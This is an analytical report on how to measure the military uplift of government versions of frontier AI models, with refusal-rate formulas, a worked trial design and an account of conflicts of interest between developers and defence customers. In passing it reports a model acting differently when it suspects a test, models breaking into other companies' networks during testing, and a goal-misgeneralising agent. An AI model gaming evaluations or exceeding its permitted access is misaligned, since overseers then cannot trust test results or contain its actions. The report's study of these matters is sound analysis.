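A closed model may still refuse requests that a government's contract permits. Developers train their models to decline certain requests and often add separate filters, and a contract exception changes neither. An analyst with security clearance who pastes in a document marked "secret" may therefore get the same reply as someone who stole it. That reply is reasonable caution in a public model but a fault in one used by an intelligence agency.

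Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025, when agencies were already using the models on classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to supply custom models to such customers. xAI promised its own in July 2025, according to Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies*.

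Anthropic listed four differences between its Claude Gov models and its ordinary models. Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. The last three are gains in skill, so a test of the public model would miss them even if that model never refused anything.

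The March 2026 complaint describes the change in refusals more broadly than the 2025 announcement did. It says Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests related to military operations, threat analysis or the handling of classified documents. Helping with a military operation goes beyond the clerical task of reading a classified document, so the announcement gave a rather modest impression of what Anthropic had changed. The complaint also says that Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and that it considered the models incapable of conducting such warfare responsibly.

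### OpenAI's Mission Models

OpenAI's counterpart is its Mission Models. The dispute over their "minimal refusal rates" depends on a document that The Intercept obtained, which has the version number P00003. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded contract with the same version number.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the first paper appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft. "We rejected that language", he said, and the Pentagon agreed to take it out.

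The Pentagon changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and days afterwards said that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

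A filing mistake is quite possible, since drafts of a contract often share a version number and the two parties now agree about what they signed. Either could settle the question by releasing the signed page. But the dispute is narrower than it first appears, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. The Mission Models also outlasted the disputed wording, since the contract of 27 February still has a section on them, though it is redacted.

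Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that answers almost every military request but declines to help with a nerve agent. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models and would not remove key safeguards to improve performance. It added that other developers had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's statement does not rule out a lower refusal rate on lawful military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, which would make it of little use in a targeting cell.

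### How refusals distort a measurement

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a model adds to a set of military tasks and can test only the public version. Let U be the full uplift, the average gain if the model answered every request, and let r be the share of requests it refuses. A refused request leaves users with the tools they already had, so it adds nothing. The test will then show roughly

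measured uplift ≈ (1 − r)U

If U is 30 percentage points and the model refuses half the requests, the evaluator measures 15 points. An equally capable government version that refused only 5 per cent of requests would deliver 28.5 points on the same tasks, nearly twice the published figure.

The formula assumes that refusals fall evenly across the tasks. If half the tasks have an uplift of 50 points and half have an uplift of 10, the average is still 30. A model that refuses all of the first half shows a measured uplift of 5 points, and one that refuses all of the second half shows 25, although both refuse 50 per cent of requests. Developers train models to refuse the requests they consider most dangerous, and in military work these may well be the ones where the model's help adds the most uplift. If so, the formula underestimates the gap between the public and government versions.

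The formula also assumes that a refusal costs the user no time, that users don't get around refusals by rewording their requests, and that the model either helps fully or refuses outright. Evasive answers violate the last assumption because they lower the score without being counted as refusals. The formula also assumes that the two versions are equally skilled, which is not true of Claude Gov, according to Anthropic's description.

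An evaluator who knows r can try to correct for refusals by dividing the measured uplift by (1 − r). In the first example, dividing 15 by 0.5 recovers the 30 points. The correction becomes less reliable as refusals rise. At a refusal rate of 90 per cent, the same model shows an uplift of 3 points, and a measurement error of one point would shift the corrected figure by 10 points. If the model refuses everything, the test gives no information about U.

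Evaluators sometimes avoid the problem by testing a version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. This brings r close to zero, but evaluators need the developer's cooperation to do it. A helpful-only model also lacks any extra training on defence material that the government's model has had, and the evaluator will not have the classified data and military software that the government's users have.

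The refusal rate has to be measured, because a developer's written rules are a poor guide to it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (November 2026) described simulated targeting trials by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of the trials. It therefore refused in at most 31 per cent of them, although Anthropic's usage policy forbids targeting. The trials do not show how often Claude Gov would make the same mistake.

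Developers report their test results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. The figures in a card apply to the version the developer tested. To apply them to a government version, a reader would need to know whether the developer repeated the tests on it, how often it refuses and what further training it had. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its others, but gave no scores. The same tests can produce different results, because a model that Anthropic built to refuse less ought to score differently on any test where refusing raises the score, unless the testers also changed which requests it should refuse.

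### What a developer can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not learn from real use on classified networks what the tests had missed, which is why Dario Amodei had no answer for Bloomberg about the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who said Claude was used in the wider attack on Iran, but the Pentagon had not explained what the model did.

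In the same interview, Amodei said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision and he thought that principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web correctly objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have had in mind how Maven works in general, but that is not evidence that a human made the final decision in this strike. An exception that depends on a human decision can be relied on only as far as someone can check that a human made it, and Anthropic, which wrote the condition, could not check.

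Anthropic has made the same point in court, in response to the Pentagon's accusation that it seeks control over military operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in a filing that it has no visibility into its models after the Pentagon deploys them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test the models beforehand. Anthropic has a motive in this case to stress how little it can do, but Amodei's answer to Bloomberg fits the same account and did not help the company. If the account is right, the usage policy on those networks is a promise by the customer that Anthropic cannot enforce.

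The judges were not sure that the absence of a kill switch settled much. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested to Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today". His remark was about trust in a supplier, but it applies equally to measuring uplift. A military that replaces its model every few months needs a new estimate of uplift each time, and a developer without access to the network can contribute only what it learned before delivery.

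OpenAI says it provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses), and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. It expects this to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could, perhaps including how often its models refuse. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the contract's oversight section is redacted.

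Even complete logs would not be enough to measure military uplift. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and a log could show how many a model had proposed and how quickly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked of such numbers, "are they the right targets?" To answer him, an evaluator would need the military's own assessments of what it hit and an estimate of what the same staff would have chosen without the model.

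## What developers test for and how military uplift could be measured

An evaluator could put Shanahan's question to officers in an exercise long before a war, but someone must first decide that military capability is worth testing. Frontier developers decide what to test for in their risk frameworks, where Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on other dangers.

### Where war appears in the risk frameworks

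The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to invent new ones. A third covers AI systems able to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and the fourth covers models that automate research. Only the research threshold mentions conventional arms. It applies to AI that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, "weapons development" and AI.

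For this threshold, Anthropic currently tests models only on AI research and not on weapons development. It considers AI research easier to assess and closer to what models do well, and it expects faster AI research to bring on the other dangers. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. A model that halved the time an arms maker needs to design a new aircraft would not, by itself, meet either condition. No threshold covers military planning, targeting or the use of autonomous weapons.

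Even for AI research, Anthropic does not quite measure uplift. When it revised the policy in July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress held steady but would have been much slower without AI tools, even though the uplift in that case is large. An army that lost half its planners and used a model to maintain its output could be in the same position. Anthropic chose this approach because it wants to detect when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

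Anthropic discusses government use in connection with sabotage. It expects that its threshold for misaligned systems, those that pursue aims their operators did not intend, may one day apply to AI inside governments. Its concern is that a model might work against the officials who use it, not that it might make them more capable.

In March 2025, according to its version history, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026 and later amended, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for radiological or nuclear ones. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons still concerns well-funded teams. A footnote compares what such a team could do with what it could do in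 a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. That fixed date avoids the problem with measuring each model only against its predecessor, and Anthropic could use the same wording for a military headquarters.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, from Research Categories, for which the company is still working out how the harm would occur and how to test for it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, counts three main categories with thresholds, two of which are biology/chemistry and cyber. It expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set the thresholds, above all for cyber, and notes that the framework has almost nothing on the tests themselves.

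OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The danger from better military staff planning would probably be plausible and measurable, and wars are severe enough. It could easily fail the novelty test, because armies already plan wars without AI. The framework may therefore not cover a model that makes an existing danger easier to create, however large the gain.

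### The reasons for these choices, and the objections

According to its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic looks for risks that combine high damage with high likelihood, involve a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and are plausible in light of history. It also gives priority to risks that offer little early warning. Anthropic argues that it can build better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin".

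Conventional war ranks high on the historical test because it has killed far more people than biological attacks have. AI's contribution is harder to isolate, because an army's strength also depends on its weapons, training and supplies. A military build-up usually gives some warning, but adopting a model on classified networks might not.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), cover biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI, and automated research. They include automated research only in fields that could accelerate or amplify the other three dangers. Faster development of conventional arms would seldom qualify, although Anthropic's own policy names weapons development.

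Anthropic treats conventional weapons as a misuse problem. It listed their development among seven areas of harm in its September 2026 threat report, and it enforces its usage policy against requests for help with it. Once a government customer has an exception from that policy, the policy does not forbid that customer's military planning tasks, and the company's risk framework has no threshold that covers them. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework, but has no military threshold to apply when reviewing a contract for military planning.

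Public evidence on a government-specific model can be very limited, as the February report's entry for Claude Gov shows. Anthropic describes the model's capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of the models it is based on, although it had announced Claude Gov as better at reading intelligence and defence documents. In an evaluation, the version based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed roughly the same as the ordinary model, but the entry lists "unknown" for the other versions.

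Critics have objected to the choice of domains, though mostly because of other dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz called it "odd" to leave cyber attacks out of the core threats. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thought a developer has to deal with them in practice. The same could be said of conventional military capability, although some of those who would gain it are the developer's customers.

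Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low in any domain, which would include weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's evaluators had seen material that Anthropic did not publish, and they expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026).

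### Reliability and uplift

Military buyers want to know whether a system is reliable, meaning it does what its user intends, repeatedly and under pressure. Reliability is different from uplift, because even a perfectly reliable system can add nothing to what the staff's existing software does, and an error-prone one can add a good deal if the staff catch its mistakes.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable AI safety benchmarks. It proposes measuring accuracy on specific tasks, compliance with rules of engagement, speed, and resistance to manipulated data. These would measure uplift only if testers also had the same figures for staff working without the system. The memo's proposal to test people and AI together comes closer to measuring uplift.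 It gives the example of ACE, a Pentagon research programme on AI for air combat, in which test pilots often overrode the system too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the AI alone would not have revealed.

CNAS notes that the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models. CNAS also describes an experiment that such a framework would have to take into account. Researchers trained an AI agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. CNAS worries that a military system trained for tactical success could similarly disregard the risk of escalation. An assessor who counted only battles won would record an uplift even if the model's plans widened the war.

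Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In some evaluations of misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. CNAS found only limited research on whether a military setting changes how models behave.

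The Vals AI trials, in which Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked a primary school as a target, also tested reliability, since they show how often the model made a grave mistake. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports on cyber capability and on how the models respond to prompts that touch on the usage policy. The usage-policy results help show whether a model declines what it should, but not how much a customer with an exception to the policy would gain from the model.

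Anthropic's September 2026 tests of intelligence work measured model capability and used rough proxies for human performance. In one test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. The median case was about 37,000 words long. Anthropic estimated that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read it, while Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to finish its assessment. No analyst did the task, so the model's accuracy can't be compared with a human's.

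Anthropic compared its models' ability to locate photographs with results from players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street image comes from. Players in the top division had a median error of 151 km, compared with 37 km for Anthropic's best model. The players saw different pictures from the models and could move around in them, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that the best model is better at this than most analysts would be.

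### Designing a trial

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model helps officers write workable plans.

**Users.** Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. Military planners are professionals, and a model that greatly helps a beginner may add little to their work. The researcher should therefore recruit officers who work as planners and give them time to learn the tool. With only an afternoon's training, some would probably ignore good advice, as the ACE pilots did, and others would accept bad advice. The trial should use the version of the model that the military will receive.

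The task should be a complete planning problem that the officers could finish in a day or two. It should be new, because published war games and their solutions may be in a model's training data. Anthropic checked for this kind of exposure in a test that used old public posts. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 authors and asked where they lived, and no model did better than always guessing New York.

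The difficulty of the task can change the result as much as the choice of model does. On one simulated engineering task in Anthropic's tests, its best model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in the easiest setting, and Kimi K3 in 15 per cent. Across all nine settings, the figures were 20 per cent and 1.6 per cent. Including the harder settings therefore narrows the gap between the models from 65 percentage points to 18, but raises the ratio from about 5 to more than 12. An assessor could accurately report either a smaller or a larger advantage, depending on whether they use the gap or the ratio.

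The researcher randomly assigns officers to work with the model or, as a control group, without it. If officers chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the model, and the effect of their enthusiasm would look like uplift. Both groups get the same time and the same ordinary tools, including any free AI model that the staff could use instead. Officers who are given the new model but barely use it are still counted in their original group, because a real headquarters would also have officers like them.

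Experienced planners score each plan as workable or not, using criteria they agreed on beforehand and without knowing which group produced it. The researcher also records how long each plan took to produce, and separately counts serious errors, such as an attack on a protected site, so that faster work does not offset them.

The **threshold** sets in advance how large a gain would matter and what would follow from it. This is the hardest step to justify with evidence, since a better plan adds little military capability if the force lacks the fuel or aircraft to carry it out. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, noting that shortages of material will often still hold groups back.

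### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial, 50 officers write a plan without the model and 50 write one with it. If 20 officers in the first group (40 per cent) and 27 or 28 in the second (about 55 per cent) produce a workable plan, the measured gain is about 15 percentage points.

Chance could account for some of this, because the group with the model may have happened to include better planners. If p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ the rate with it and n the number of people in each group, the standard error of the gain is

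√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n] = √[(0.40 × 0.60)/50 + (0.55 × 0.45)/50] ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly −4 to +34 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true gain. The result is compatible with a model that makes planning slightly worse and with one that nearly doubles the number of workable plans.

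Other reasonable designs would lead to different intervals. The figures below use the same approximation.

| Design | Measured gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 officers per group, ordinary software as the baseline | 15 points | −4 to +34 |
| The same, but the control group has a free AI model and reaches 50% | 5 points | −15 to +25 |
| 50 officers in all, each working once with the model and once without | 15 points | +1 to +29 |
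| 50 officers per group, working in teams of five | 15 points | −28 to +58 |

When each officer works both with and without the model, the comparison depends less on who was assigned to which group. The interval in the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between an officer's two results. Each officer needs two different problems of similar difficulty, and half the officers should start with the model, since those who use it first may carry what they learn into the unaided exercise.

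Testing teams instead of individuals better reflects how a headquarters works, but a team of five that writes one plan provides one result instead of five. Fifty officers per group would then provide only ten results, so the interval would be only a rough guide. A realistic trial of whole headquarters would therefore need hundreds of officers, who have other duties.

The assessor also chooses how to describe the gain. The same 15-point gain can be reported as 38 per cent more workable plans or a quarter fewer failures. With an 80 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one, the same results give a range of about +2 to +28, and the assessor could report that the model helps.

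Whether to restrict the model depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose a rule restricts any model that adds more than 10 points. An assessor who goes by the best estimate would restrict this one, because its estimated gain is 15 points. An assessor who requires proof of danger would not, because the interval extends well below 10. One who requires proof of safety would restrict it, because the true gain could be far above 10. Raising the limit to 20 points would change the decision only for the assessor who goes by the best estimate.

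A larger trial would narrow these disagreements. If a model raises the success rate from 40 to 55 per cent, a trial with 50 officers per group would produce a 95 per cent interval entirely above zero only about one time in three. The rest of the time, an assessor could report "no statistically significant uplift" despite the 15-point gain. Researchers would need around 170 officers per group to detect the gain four times in five. Showing that a model adds little would take even more officers. If both groups succeeded exactly 40 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 185 in each to rule out a gain of 10 points.

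## How a defence customer can bias a developer's assessment

An assessor can truthfully report the same trial as "no statistically significant uplift" or as "38 per cent more workable plans". A conflict of interest puts the assessor's judgement at risk by giving them a reason to prefer one description over the other. A developer that sells to the Pentagon can have such a conflict even if its staff act in good faith and their assessments are correct.

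The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) likewise directs American officials to prevent unfair competitive advantage and "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment". The four 2025 agreements with frontier developers fall outside these rules because they are "other transactions". The rules are still a useful guide because officials and bidders have argued for decades over when a contractor's advice can be trusted.

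### Three kinds of conflict

The leading decision is about health care. In the early 1990s the military's health programme hired the consulting firm Lewin-VHI to help evaluate bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. One bidder, QualMed, planned to give about $183 million of the work to a company with the same parent as Lewin-VHI. QualMed won, and two rivals complained to GAO, the congressional watchdog that hears bid protests. GAO ruled the award improper and recommended that the programme terminate QualMed's contract (*Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care*, 1995).

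GAO had no evidence that the consultants had favoured their sister company, but held that it needed none, because it presumes harm from a significant conflict unless the agency has dealt with it. The agency had instead relied on an account written by the conflicted companies, who left out the $183 million and stated that the two sister companies shared no officers, although they had the same corporate secretary. GAO called it "unreasonable on its face" to let a firm describe and resolve its own conflict, however honest its employees.

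The decision sorted conflicts into three kinds: biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. According to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, the regulation implies these categories without stating them. The Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a rule proposed that January, would have added definitions. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the present administration kept the older provisions instead when it rewrote the rulebook, and promised a policy on conflicts of interest later. The rewrite was still unfinished in June 2026, when the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) announced two further packages.

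Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps to write the requirements for a later purchase and could skew them towards its own product. In the regulation's example, a company that writes the performance criteria for a data system may not then compete to supply the hardware in the first purchase. The four developers advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. One of them could recommend that the Pentagon judge planning software by how many options it offers per minute. AI tools pass that test easily, but it is a poor measure of whether the plans work.

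Even under the ordinary rules, the four companies might be allowed to make such a recommendation and then sell the software. The regulation exempts contractors that did the development work, on the grounds that their head start is "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair", and cases in which more than one contractor helped to prepare the work statement. These exemptions concern fairness between bidders, and do not make the advice more accurate if all four companies would like the Pentagon to buy more frontier AI.

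Impaired objectivity is the kind of conflict of interest that matters most for measuring uplift. It arises when a firm's work for the government requires it to judge itself or a company it has ties to. A developer that briefs the Pentagon on how well its own model performs is in roughly that position, though it is not formally evaluating bids. It might respond by separating the researchers who test models from the people who sell them. GAO considered such firewalls "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the conflict belongs to the organisation and not to individual employees. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes a later case in which GAO doubted a firewall for the same reason. This view probably understates how much a firewall affects behaviour, since a tester who never hears about a contract is less likely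 to skew a result in its favour, but somebody senior still oversees both the testing and the sales.

Unequal access to information means that one bidder holds government information that its rivals lack. The 2025 agreements allow the developers to receive the Pentagon's benchmark data and threat briefings. GAO treats this kind of conflict purely as a matter of competitive advantage, but with AI models it could also bias a measurement. A company that holds the Pentagon's test problems might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then overstate what it adds on new problems. The January 2025 proposal would have clarified that a "natural advantage" from earlier government work is not in itself a conflict. That is reasonable for a contractor that has learned how its customer works, but training a model on the customer's test problems gives a different kind of advantage,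 and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Forecasts of risk from the companies themselves

A clause in all four agreements has the developers assess their own products by supplying "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which The Intercept describes as predictions of the dangers those products might pose in future. The stated reason is that frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of new models.

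Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this claim was dubious and had dangerous implications. She said the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that benefit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help build guardrails. In her view, letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", because it lets them settle questions of life and death. She would rely on independent assessment instead, a position the AI Now Institute has also published.

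The case for the contracts is stronger than the case against them on the question of what developers know. A developer works with a new model before any customer sees it, so few people can better tell an official what is coming soon. Khlaaf's example of the break-ins can also support either side, since the public learned of them partly because the companies disclosed them.

Her argument about judgement is stronger. A forecast that hostile states will soon have some capability warns the Pentagon, but also gives it a reason to buy the forecaster's product first. The clause formally leaves the Pentagon to decide what to do, but in practice an adviser can end up making the decision. In an earlier round of the health-care case, GAO had found that the agency's evaluators adopted Lewin-VHI's judgement without meaningful review, and that some did not realise the consultants had replaced the bidders'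 cost estimates with their own. The danger of something similar has grown at the Pentagon, which has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems, according to Toh and Ayoub.

Having four forecasters helps a little, because officials can ask why if three companies expect a capability next year and the fourth does not. The 2025 proposal recommended seeking advice from more than one contractor for this reason. But comparing the forecasts will not expose a bias that all four companies share. The forecasts are also not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Khlaaf's description fits them.

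### Where bias can enter an assessment

A defence customer could bias a developer's assessment upward or downward. The customer wants to hear that a model adds a great deal to its forces, while regulators or a worried public may see the same gain as a danger. The developer therefore has a reason to report a high figure to the customer and a low one to regulators and the public, or to measure the gain carefully only for the customer.

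Bias begins with the choice of which domains to assess. Anthropic's risk framework has no threshold for military planning or targeting. There are only weak grounds for inferring that a defence customer caused this omission, because the framework already centred on catastrophic weapons in June 2024, a year before the Pentagon agreement. A contract is more likely to keep such a gap open than to create it. In a comparable case from health research, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 per cent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, the programme as a whole would still have drawn attention away from the sponsors' products.

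Developers also set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its thresholds twice in 2026, and neither revision has a known link to a defence customer. Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms when it made the first revision in February, so it is unlikely to have made that change to favour the Pentagon.

Testers' effort is harder to observe, but it affects a model's score. They can draw out more of what a model can do with better prompts, extra software, further training and repeated attempts. A company has a commercial reason to try hard when a buyer is watching. The best-scoring company in DASH 3 did so, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave a result for only one version of Claude Gov. This difference in effort is documented, but its link to a commercial motive is an inference. Anthropic may have thought the versions too similar to be worth retesting.

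There is better evidence that wording varies with the audience. Anthropic described Claude Gov's refusals differently in public and in court, and OpenAI and the Pentagon gave different accounts of their agreement. These accounts could all be true and still give each audience a different impression.

The customer's influence is plainest at publication, because the government redacted the contract passages on testing and oversight. Readers cannot tell whether the Pentagon or the company wanted these passages hidden, or whether they would embarrass either.

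A defence customer's last opportunity to bias an assessment comes when the developer decides how to act on the result. Google must help adjust its filters when the government asks. If a developer with the same obligation tightened its filters after finding a troubling gain in military capability, the customer that benefits most could ask it to loosen them again for its own use. The obligation is documented, but no such request has become public.

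### The size of the money motive

Money would be the simplest explanation for any bias, but the amounts are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. A $200 million ceiling spread over two years is at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. The table compares those revenues with the sum the Pentagon committed at signing, the full ceiling, and a hypothetical contract as large as Palantir's agreement with the Army, which Toh and Ayoub put at up to $10 billion over ten years.

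| Income from the Pentagon | Per quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million committed at signing, over two years | $0.25 million | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| $200 million ceiling, over two years | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| $10 billion ceiling, over ten years (hypothetical) | $250 million | 18% | 1.5% |

On these figures, Anthropic would have been foolish to falsify a safety assessment for the sake of the 2025 agreement. Even a contract as large as Palantir's would now add only 1.5 per cent to its revenue. Relative to revenue, the prospect of such a contract would have been much larger in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic signed, and would be larger today for a developer with lower sales.

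A company's total revenue may also be the wrong figure to compare with. In the health-care case, GAO criticised the account for stating the subcontract's value only as a share of earnings, when an earlier version had used revenue, because the change made the conflict look smaller. At a frontier developer, $25 million a quarter may be a negligible share of company revenue but most of the annual target for the team that sells to governments. Whether that team has any say over testing depends on the company's internal organisation, which revenue figures do not show.

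### Pressures other than revenue

A prototype agreement can also lead to a production contract. Toh and Ayoub estimate from several years of spending forecasts that programmes for autonomous systems and for AI in surveillance and intelligence could cost more than $75 billion. A developer that hopes to win some of that money has a reason to stay on good terms with the department now, whatever its current contract pays.

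The developer also has reason to fear its customer. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, and every other supplier could see what might follow a refusal. In finance, penalties are supposed to discourage leniency. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts the complaint that rating agencies inflate the ratings of clients who pay them when neither the loss of reputation nor the fear of regulators is enough to deter them. The two largest agencies, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, reached settlements with the US government for inflating ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A defence supplier may instead expect its own customer to punish it for being too strict.

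Developers and the Army also share some staff. In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, as lieutenant colonels in a special reserve detachment. They advise the Army on its AI strategy and on how soldiers should use AI. The Army says they will not take part in its contracts with companies, but Toh and Ayoub point out that the executives' advice could still increase demand for their employers' products.

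Medicine and finance offer evidence on ties of this sort, though it is weaker than the evidence on direct payment. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that the lead researchers had financial ties to the industry in about two-thirds of them. IFLScience's *Industry-Funded Drug Trials Produce More Positive Findings* reports such ties in more than three-quarters of trials with positive results and 49 per cent of those with negative ones. Companies may seek out researchers who work on promising drugs, so the ties need not have caused the results. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined a connection that involved no fee. Two investment firms together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's, which rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when they came from companies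 in which those firms had important stakes. The gap widened with the size of the stake and the time the firms had held it.

Shared beliefs may matter more than any of these ties. Anthropic and Pentagon officials have both argued against letting rival states lead in AI. Someone who holds that view may welcome a large uplift for American forces and never think to measure it as a danger. Conflict-of-interest rules don't cover such beliefs. A company's sales and its convictions can also favour the same decisions for years, and then nobody, including the people involved, can say which of them shaped a decision.

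### Measured effects in medicine and finance

Frontier developers have published too few assessments of military uplift for anyone to measure how much a defence customer biases the results. Drug trials are the closest comparison to a developer's own testing, because the maker of the product often pays for the test.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) isolated the effect of the sponsor by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and was the sole funder of 14 trials against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

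Those trials all assigned patients at random, and neither doctors nor patients knew who received which drug. Manufacturer-sponsored trials also closely resembled the others in length, dosage and type of patient. Most of the difference arose after the trials were run, because those that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The difference shrank once leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. This suggests that an AI developer could run every test properly and still mislead by publishing only some of the results.

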